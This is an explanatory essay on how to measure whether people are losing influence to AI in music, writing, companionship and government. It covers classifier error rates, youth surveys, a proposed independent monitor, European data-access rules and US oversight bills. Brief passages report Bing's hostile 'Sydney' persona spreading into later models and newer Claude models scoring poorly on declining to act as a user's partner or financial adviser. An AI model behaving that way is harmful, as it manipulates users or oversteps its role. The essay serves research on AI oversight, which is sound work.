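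Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because uploaders had bots play the songs to collect royalties. If the proportion is similar now, people listening to AI tracks could account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and it credits this policy for their low number of streams. A service that recommended the same tracks to the same people might report a much higher share. The 1–3% therefore partly measures a decision by Deezer's managers, and it doesn't show that listeners have rejected AI music. The managers' decision is also human influence over culture, but only a handful of people have that influence.

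Many listeners have probably saved AI music without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in the libraries they brought with them. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none. These were different groups of people, and one track is a small part of a large library.

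These figures don't show who had the ideas. Deezer's software looks for traces that AI models leave in the sound itself, so it should find nothing if a singer asks an AI for a melody and lyrics and then records them with her band. It may also classify a track as fully AI-generated when a songwriter spent a month on the song and had an AI perform it. Recording AI-written material may be common among professionals. The Decoder cites a *Rolling Stone* investigation which found that top producers and songwriters were using AI generators and keeping quiet about it for fear of a public backlash.

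### Estimating how much text AI writes

AI text has no equivalent of those traces in the sound, so researchers infer its origin from the wording. Many use a classifier, a program trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell them apart. The marketing firm Graphite ran one on 65,000 English-language web articles for *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). The AI share rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, reached about half of new articles by November 2024 and then levelled off through May 2025, when the data end. As with music, production and consumption differed. Graphite also found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results.

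The share in newspapers is much lower. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used a classifier called Pangram on 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers and on topics such as weather and technology. The researchers also examined 45,000 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. These were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as the same papers' news articles, and many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures. A low overall share could therefore hide a good deal of AI use in opinion pieces, where it matters most because they are meant to influence what people think. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% did not disclose the use of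 AI.

The share of articles written by AI is hardest to measure when it is low, because a classifier sometimes flags human writing by mistake. If AI wrote 200 of 10,000 articles, or 2%, a classifier that catches 99% of AI articles and wrongly flags 4% of human ones will flag 198 AI articles and 392 human ones. The AI share will appear to be 5.9%, almost three times the true figure, and people will have written about two thirds of the flagged articles. If AI had written half of the articles, the same classifier would have given 51.5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

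Researchers can correct for this with the formula that an office can use to estimate its AI's error rate from planted errors:

AI share = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Here d is the chance that the classifier flags an AI article, and f is the chance that it flags a human one. In the example, (5.9% − 4%) / (99% − 4%) gives back 2%. But the answer depends heavily on f. A researcher who thought f was 5% would get about 1%, and one who thought it was 3% would get about 3%.

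For the newspapers, an f of 4% would reduce the 9% to about 5%, while an f of 0.1% would leave it almost unchanged. Some independent evidence suggests that many of the flags were right. Flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain invented claims, a well-known fault of AI models, and there is no obvious reason why articles written by people and flagged by mistake would contain them so often.

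Deezer's figures are less vulnerable to false flags, at least for uploads. The company says its software wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, which would mean fewer than ten a day. The 57% figure for new subscribers is weaker, because one wrongly flagged track is enough to put someone in that group. At a rate of one in 10,000, a library of 1,000 human-made tracks would have about a 10% chance of containing one.

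Another method estimates how much AI is used across a large set of texts, without classifying each one. Researchers take words that AI models overuse, project from earlier years how often those words should appear, and attribute the excess to AI. If a word should have appeared in 1% of scientific abstracts and appears in 4%, AI probably helped write at least 3% of them. The true figure could be much higher, because plenty of AI text doesn't contain that word. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to more than 15 million abstracts and estimated that AI had helped write at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

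### When people start to sound like AI

Counting excess words works only if people keep writing as they did before, and there is evidence that they have begun to change even how they speak. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. It found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use more of the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift".

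Some of the academics may have been reading scripts written by AI, which would not show that their own vocabulary had changed. To avoid this problem, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek studied unscripted conversation in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), using 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the change, since words also come into fashion without it. People who host technology podcasts also probably use AI more than most people do.

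The spread of a few adverbs and verbs matters here because it shows a cultural pattern passing from machines to people, apparently without anyone choosing it, though the change in vocabulary is a trivial loss, if it is a loss at all. Measuring the share of culture that people produce would miss this influence, because the speaker is human. It would also miss opinions that people pick up from AI writing help and then express in their own words.

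If people keep adopting AI's phrasing, word counts will attribute too much text to AI, and classifiers may flag more human authors. The estimated share of AI text could then rise even if nobody used AI more. The estimate could also be too low. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became less common in academic abstracts soon after researchers pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT, presumably because authors began to remove it. Newer models also have different writing habits.

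Researchers can keep recalibrating their methods only if they have recent writing that they know came from people. Almost all writing from before late 2022 came from people, but it becomes less representative of current prose every year. Essays written by hand in supervised exams would be a better sample, although people usually write differently in exams than in, say, newspaper columns. Even a perfect sample would not show whether a style originated with people, because a student who had learned to write from a chatbot would still write like one in an exam.

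### Companions and advisers

AI also reaches people through conversations that nobody publishes. Between May and August 2026, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* explains that these figures are medians across the countries and that the advice concerned a worry or a decision. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) adds that Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries, so the percentages may not hold for all young people there.

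Young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness than other young people, after Gallup adjusted for other factors. If 25% of the others were severely lonely, about 36% of those with an AI companion would be. Gallup says it cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Around 93% of young people had a close friend they saw in person, so most of those with AI companions presumably had human friends too.

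Kulveit and colleagues ask about the depth of these relationships as well as their number, and depth varies widely. Among people who used AI as a companion, 45% of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of Poles. A survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI. A third of those people, or about 9% of American adult internet users, consider it a friend.

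None of this measures influence. The 68% who had asked for advice could include a girl who asked whether to leave her swimming club and then did what she had already decided, so AI made no difference to her decision. They could also include a boy who left because the chatbot told him to, in which case AI may have replaced his judgement. Another boy might have used it to work out how to persuade his parents to let him stay, which would have given him more influence over his own life.

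The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* describes a survey of 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 by the Rithm Project, a non-profit. It identified two groups who said they had plenty of friends and used AI to work through their feelings. One group also talked to other people, while the other used AI instead because they felt unable to take their problems to anyone they knew. Asking how often people use AI would not separate these groups. A researcher who wanted to measure dependence would do better to ask who else a person could have talked to, and when they last did so.

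The worry for culture as a whole is less about any one piece of advice than about how many people get the same advice. Friends disagree with each other, but a few AI models advise many millions of people. When a company replaces its model, the advice to all its users can change in a single day. If researchers knew the date and saw those users' choices shift together afterward, while the choices of people using other models did not, they would have fairly good evidence of AI's influence. They would still have to ask whether the new advice had helped people do what they wanted.

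### Were people ever in charge of culture?

Most people have never had much say over which books or songs reached them. Publishers rejected manuscripts that readers might have loved, radio stations decided what to play, and more recently recommendation algorithms have selected what comes next. Musicians and video makers already adapt their work to those algorithms, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. On this view, AI is one more intermediary in a long series, and chatbots should not be blamed for a loss of influence that began with the printing press. AI has also let people who could never have afforded a studio make films and songs.

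Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs from earlier technologies that changed culture. The printing press changed how ideas spread, but people still had to write the books, read them and pass the ideas on. An idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI could in principle take over all of these roles, so an idea could survive without human believers.

Their example of an early step in this direction is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating, and AI companies have since trained their models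 to avoid behaving like it. The case shows that machines can carry a cultural pattern from one generation of models to the next, but not that they can do so against people's wishes.

The evidence from music also fits the older pattern for now. AI makes half of the new tracks on Deezer's busiest days, but people still decided how to treat them. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) describes a switch, due before the end of 2026, that will let listeners remove AI tracks from their searches. It is easier to see how people's influence could disappear if AI wrote the songs, chose which to recommend and also summarised the reviews.

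So the presence of an intermediary is a poor test of whether people have lost influence over culture. People lose that influence when culture stops changing in response to what they want, or when those who want something else can no longer make it and reach an audience. A falling human share could be a warning of either, but either could also happen while the amount of human work grows. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant and widely distributed than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

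A streaming service could test for the first kind of loss directly. It could play new songs by unknown musicians to small random groups of listeners and record how many people saved each song. If the songs that people liked most did not go on to reach more people, listeners' tastes would have little effect on what the service played. If they did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the service also helps to form those tastes. So the service could also turn off personalised recommendations for a random group of listeners for a year, then compare what they came to like with what other listeners did. But the group without recommendations would still hear some of the recommended music through friends.

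## Could an independent body monitor all this?

A streaming service has little reason to switch off its recommendations for a year to find out whether it shapes its listeners' tastes, nor does a contented town have much reason to spend €25,000 on a drill that may show it can no longer write a budget. An independent monitor could run such tests and compare the results across places and years. No such monitor seems to exist, but one could probably start testing public bodies within a few years. Private companies would be harder to test, and cultural influence would be the hardest.

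### What a monitor would need

| What the monitor needs | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| Records of what AI systems did and what people approved | AI companies and the organisations that use their systems each have part |
| Permission to run tests | The people in charge of each organisation |
| A baseline from before AI | Old files and former staff, where any are left |
| The same measurements, repeated for years | Almost nobody, except for surveys of AI use |

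In the town whose AI drafts its budget, the AI company has the staff's instructions and the AI's drafts, while the town clerk has the council minutes. A monitor would need both sets of records to check whether a councillor's request for more buses changed the next draft.

A council could permit a test with a single vote, but a monitor that tested only volunteers would underestimate the failure rate, because councils that expected to fail would not volunteer. It would be better if a law let the monitor pick towns at random. Running the four-week drill in 400 towns at €25,000 each would cost €10 million and give the national failure rate to within about five percentage points. For comparison, FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft bill from June 2026 that would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards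 and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI systems for the American government.

The baseline is the most urgent item, because nobody can collect it after a town adopts AI. The monitor could still get one from towns that have not yet done so, by recording how long their staff take to write a budget, how often councillors change it and what residents want from it.

The draft bill would also direct the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI use to their surveys. Statistical offices can ask the same question for decades, as a monitor needs to, but questions about use don't measure how much influence AI has. A question about who could do the work if the AI stopped for a month would be more useful.

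### What researchers have built so far

The agency audits planned at RAND are the most ambitious attempt to measure influence directly. In June 2026, Boudreaux said in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that they were still in development. Developers already test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the audits would add a test of how a model might affect human decision-making.

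Auditing is difficult partly because the risk of losing control depends on the organisation as well as the model. The same budget system could help a town that has a finance officer but leave a town without one dependent on it. An audit would therefore have to test each model in several settings, and it still could not replace visits to real councils. Repeating Moon and Boudreaux's proposed coalition counts over the years would cover some of what a test before release would miss.

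*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) is further along, though it measures something narrower. It tests six ways an AI assistant might support a user's agency, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. Each behaviour is tested with 500 invented requests. In one, a statistics student wants help working out why a number keeps falling, without being told the reason. An AI judge starts each reply at 10 points and deducts points for faults, such as 7 for giving the answer away.

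The 25 models they tested averaged only 42% for the best-supported behaviour. Scores also changed sharply between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for maintaining social boundaries, which includes declining to be a user's boyfriend or financial adviser, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but a fall that large is a good reason to repeat such tests with every release.

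The benchmark tests single replies to imaginary people, so it cannot show what happens to a real person afterwards. A student whose assistant withholds the answer might learn some statistics or might get the answer from another chatbot. People can also reasonably disagree about which behaviour supports agency. For example, the benchmark deducts points from an assistant that agrees to be a companion, though Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider that behaviour appropriate.

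A measure for society as a whole is much less developed. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that another co-author, Deger Turan, was trying with others to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Turan runs Metaculus, a forecasting website. Duvenaud called the claims such an index would have to capture "very vague" and very hard to make measurable, because someone has to define what it means for a group to want something and then work out what would have happened otherwise. Metaculus does not appear to have published an index under that name.

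Forecasters on Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub think overall American employment could fall by 2035, in contrast to the government's projections (Frazier and Turan 2026, *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus*). Such forecasts are relevant to the argument that people have influence partly because the economy needs their work. But Duvenaud doubts that the fraction of people in work is the right thing to ask about.

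The public website *Tracking AI Influence* has a broader scope. It aims to gather indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and social systems, alongside related news. The site is useful as a collection, but Krueger complains in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that adoption figures mix empowering uses with disempowering ones, and this criticism applies to any dashboard of this kind.

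Chan and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), instead divide the work according to who has access to which information. For AI companies' own research, they suggest that outsiders use public sources to estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power. Governments would collect more sensitive figures in confidence, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. This is a sensible way to get companies to cooperate, but the totals could hide the company of most concern. Suppose AI produces the only option in 10% of important decisions at four companies and in 90% at a fifth. The public would see an average of 26% and would not learn that one company had nearly stopped generating its own options.

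### Getting access to the data

Europe has gone furthest in giving outsiders a legal right to company data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can ask a large platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which checks them and their project before ordering the platform to provide the data.

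The record so far is discouraging, even for public data. In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. By then the law had applied to the largest platforms for more than two years. Researchers could not request internal data under the law until the end of October 2025, and platforms can ask the regulator to change a request if it would expose trade secrets or weaken their security.

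Article 40 would also be of limited use to a monitor of human influence. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the research must concern "systemic risks", which include effects on elections and public debate. A study of whether a platform's recommendations move voters' opinions might qualify, but a study of whether councils can write budgets would not. The law also does not let researchers order a new experiment, such as switching off recommendations for a random group.

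Elsewhere, outsiders mostly depend on what companies choose to publish about themselves. *Who's in Charge?* shows how valuable this can be, since it used 1.5 million Claude conversations and no outsider could have done the same study. But a company decides which questions to study with its own data and when to stop, and a company that publishes nothing could look better than one that publishes its findings.

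Chat records also have a limitation that better access would not remove. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes the distorted beliefs and actions it looked for from the more permanent loss that occurs when society excludes people from its central systems. If a company removes someone from a decision, that person will not appear in the company's chat records for that decision, so as the loss gets worse, there may be fewer conversations that show it.

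Money and expertise are further obstacles. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most people capable of evaluating the leading systems work for the companies that build them. This is a serious obstacle to testing new models, but a smaller one to running a drill in a town hall, which needs an accountant and secure storage.

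### What the American bills would check

The heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it focuses largely on voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Three bills in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

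Most of these evaluators would have no reason to look at gradual loss of influence. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in "a single incident". If AI budget systems led 10,000 towns to waste $200,000 each, the loss would total $2 billion but would not come from a single incident. The draft bill that Anthropic has promoted would set similar thresholds for blocking a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

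An older proposal comes slightly closer to monitoring this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose evaluators would also estimate the chance of serious erosions of civil liberties and competition, which can happen slowly and without casualties. But the evaluators would still be examining a model, and that would not reveal the most important facts about the town, which are that its finance officer left and nobody replaced her.

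The SAFE AI Act is the exception, though only within AI companies. It would let CAISI require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of their work. An evaluator inside the company could ask who produced the options for a major decision and whether anyone had time to consider them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Such access would be excellent for measuring influence if the law also required evaluators to measure it. However, Congress has not passed the SAFE AI Act, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

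Laws about bioweapons and cyberattacks reasonably concentrate on those dangers, so a monitor of human influence would need a different mandate and probably a different kind of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposed framework, suggests that the government could assess models faster and more independently than private firms because there are only about five leading AI companies. A monitor of human influence would have many more organisations to check, since the United States alone has tens of thousands of local governments. National audit offices may be a better starting point, since they already visit public bodies, can often demand their records, and in many countries report to parliament instead of to ministers.

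### When the government would rather not know

Governments are best able to fund a monitor and compel others to cooperate with it, but they might also have an interest in keeping it weak. Duvenaud argues that people who have lost their jobs to AI would have the time and motive to campaign for larger payments from the state. On his account, governments that let them participate fully would face constant pressure, so those that reduced their citizens' influence might find it easier to rule.

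A government can distort even ordinary statistics such as inflation. From 2007, Argentina's government interfered with the national statistics office, which then reported inflation far below independent estimates. The government later fined private economists who published higher figures. An index of citizens' influence would be easier to suppress, because people might not notice their votes mattering less the way they notice prices when they shop.

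Governments have some reasons to want the facts. A minister who learned that the tax office could not function without one foreign company's AI would probably be alarmed, whatever she thought about democracy. I expect states to measure whether their own staff can manage without AI before they measure whether policy still follows what citizens want. A monitor could protect its work on the second question by having several funders, a fixed term for its director and a legal duty to publish. Universities in other countries could hold copies of its data. A determined government could still close the monitor, but the closure would at least be visible.

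### Indicators that people learn to satisfy

Once an indicator becomes a target, people find ways to satisfy it without doing what it was meant to encourage. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to optimise for their scores. An assistant trained to ask more clarifying questions could score higher by questioning people who had already explained what they wanted.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as those about weapons and critical infrastructure. A law might require people to hold two of the three seats on a committee, with an AI in the third. The organisation could fill those two seats with busy managers who always vote with the AI. The committee would comply with the law because the managers could outvote the AI, but in practice the AI would decide everything. Without the law, however, the organisation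 might have removed the managers altogether, leaving nobody in a position to object.

Some indicators are harder to cheat on than others. The obvious way for a town to pass its drill is to keep someone who can write a budget, which is what the drill is meant to encourage. The town could have an employee secretly consult a chatbot, but the supervising accountant could make that difficult. A monitor should therefore give more weight to tests like this than to counts an organisation produces about itself, and should keep any planted errors secret. It could release old test material after a few years so outsiders could check whether the tests were fair.

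### Who reads the logs?

Even a small monitoring body might collect more records than its staff could read, so it might want to use AI to review them. *HumanAgencyBench* uses AI to write the test requests, select them and judge the models' replies. When 468 people marked 900 of the same replies, the AI judge agreed with their average mark at 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual people agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. Other AI judges ranked the models in much the same order as this one.

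These results support using AI for routine marking, but agreement among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right about agency, because similar training may have given them similar blind spots. Trends could also mislead. If a company retires the judge and its replacement is five points stricter, every assistant will seem to get worse overnight. The monitor would need to run both judges on the same replies for a while and have people check a random sample every year. Those people would need to be able to judge the replies without AI, so the monitor would have to run drills for them too.

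Reading the logs also reduces privacy. To know whether officials examine AI recommendations, a monitor might record what they opened, how long they looked at it and what they decided. An employer could use the same log to find people who slow things down by disagreeing with the AI. Reviewers who expected this would disagree less, as the Polish caseworkers who feared their supervisors did, so the monitoring would contribute to the loss of control it was meant to detect. Records of private conversations with chatbots would be even more sensitive.

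The monitor can avoid much of this by collecting less. A random sample of about 1,000 decisions is enough to estimate the share of decisions with a given feature to within roughly three percentage points, whether an office makes 100,000 decisions a year or 10 million. The monitor could also remove reviewers' names before analysing the sample and refuse to give employers results for individuals. Sampling is less suitable for rare decisions with very high stakes, such as closing a hospital, but the public usually has a stronger claim to know how officials made those.

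### One number or several?

Journalists and politicians would probably want a single score. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), a paper on AI agents and robots, finds that no one indicator can capture even the economic side of the change, because investment, adoption, electricity use and employment belong to separate sets of statistics. Adding politics and culture makes the problem harder, since someone has to decide how much each should count. In this invented example, a higher score means more human influence:

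| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 80 | 60 |
| Politics | 50 | 65 |
| Index with equal weights | 65 | 62.5 |
| Index in which politics counts double | 60 | 63.3 |

Whether people have lost or gained influence depends on the weights, and no measurement can show which weights are correct. An average also assumes that more influence in one area makes up for less in another. A country that scored 90 for its economy, 90 for its politics and 0 for its culture would have the same average as one that scored 60 for each.

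Changes in one area may also cause changes in another. Sahoo argues that culture comes first because it forms the values people use to govern. In this account, a distorted culture leads to distorted politics, then to poor regulation of the economy, faster adoption of AI, and further distortion of culture. If so, an index should give culture extra weight as an early warning. But the causes could easily run the other way. For example, people who lose their jobs may spend more time with AI companions. A monitor that kept the indicators separate could check which tended to change first, though it would need many years of data from many countries to learn much.

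Nobody knows what score should cause alarm, either. Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state, in which one minimal coalition settles everything, but it does not specify how close a society can get to that state before it can no longer turn back. No society is known to have passed that point because of AI, so there are no past cases to base a threshold on. A threshold is easier to set for individual institutions, because a drill like the town's has a pass mark set in advance. The monitor could therefore publish the share of towns, hospitals and agencies that fail such drills, which people can understand without agreeing on any weights.

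### The argument over whether democracy is declining

Political scientists have had a dispute much like the one a monitor would face. Well-known indices such as those from the V-Dem project, which relies heavily on ratings by country experts, showed democracy declining around the world during the 2010s. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at facts that take less judgement to measure, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

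Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become harsher, perhaps because the news was full of stories about threats to democracy. They also considered whether leaders were weakening democracy in subtler ways that such facts would not show. They could not rule this out, but thought the existing evidence did not establish it.

Researchers from V-Dem replied that choosing and combining "objective" facts also takes judgement, that these facts cover only part of democracy, and that there was little evidence of experts becoming systematically harsher. Michael Miller, another political scientist, argued that Little and Meng's approach works particularly badly within democracies. A government can pressure judges and broadcasters for years and still lose an election.

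Both sides' worries would apply more strongly to a monitor of human influence. The loss it would look for leaves elections, job titles and council votes in place, so easily checked facts could stay the same while people lost influence. Expert ratings would detect more of it, but experts read a lot about AI, and a year of frightening headlines could lower their ratings even if human influence had not changed.

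V-Dem partly corrects for changing standards by asking experts to rate short descriptions of invented cases as well as real countries, so that researchers can see how strict each expert is. A monitor could copy this by having its experts rate the same ten imaginary towns every year. If their average rating fell by eight points for the imaginary towns and ten points for real ones, most of the apparent decline would probably have come from a change in the experts' standards.

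Metaculus instead uses crowd forecasts. Its Democracy Threat Index combines forecasts on 153 questions about American democracy, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. This could give warning before such events happen. But Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* points out that partisans could flood the site with extreme forecasts, and that whoever picks the questions can bias the result. The index's figures for years before 2025 are especially doubtful because the questions were written in 2025. Its creators may have focused on new threats and left out familiar ones, which would make American democracy look healthier in those earlier years than it was.

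An index of AI's effects written in 2026 would have the same bias. It would also need questions that someone could eventually answer, unlike "Have people lost influence?" Duvenaud hopes that AI can improve such forecasts. He and others are training models only on text from before a given year, such as 1930, to see how well they predict what came next. This could show whether a method predicts headlines well, but not whether it predicts influence, because there are no past measurements of influence to test it on.

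A monitor that ran regular drills would start to supply them. Metaculus could then ask forecasters what share of the next 400 towns will fail the drill, and everyone would know the answer within a year.
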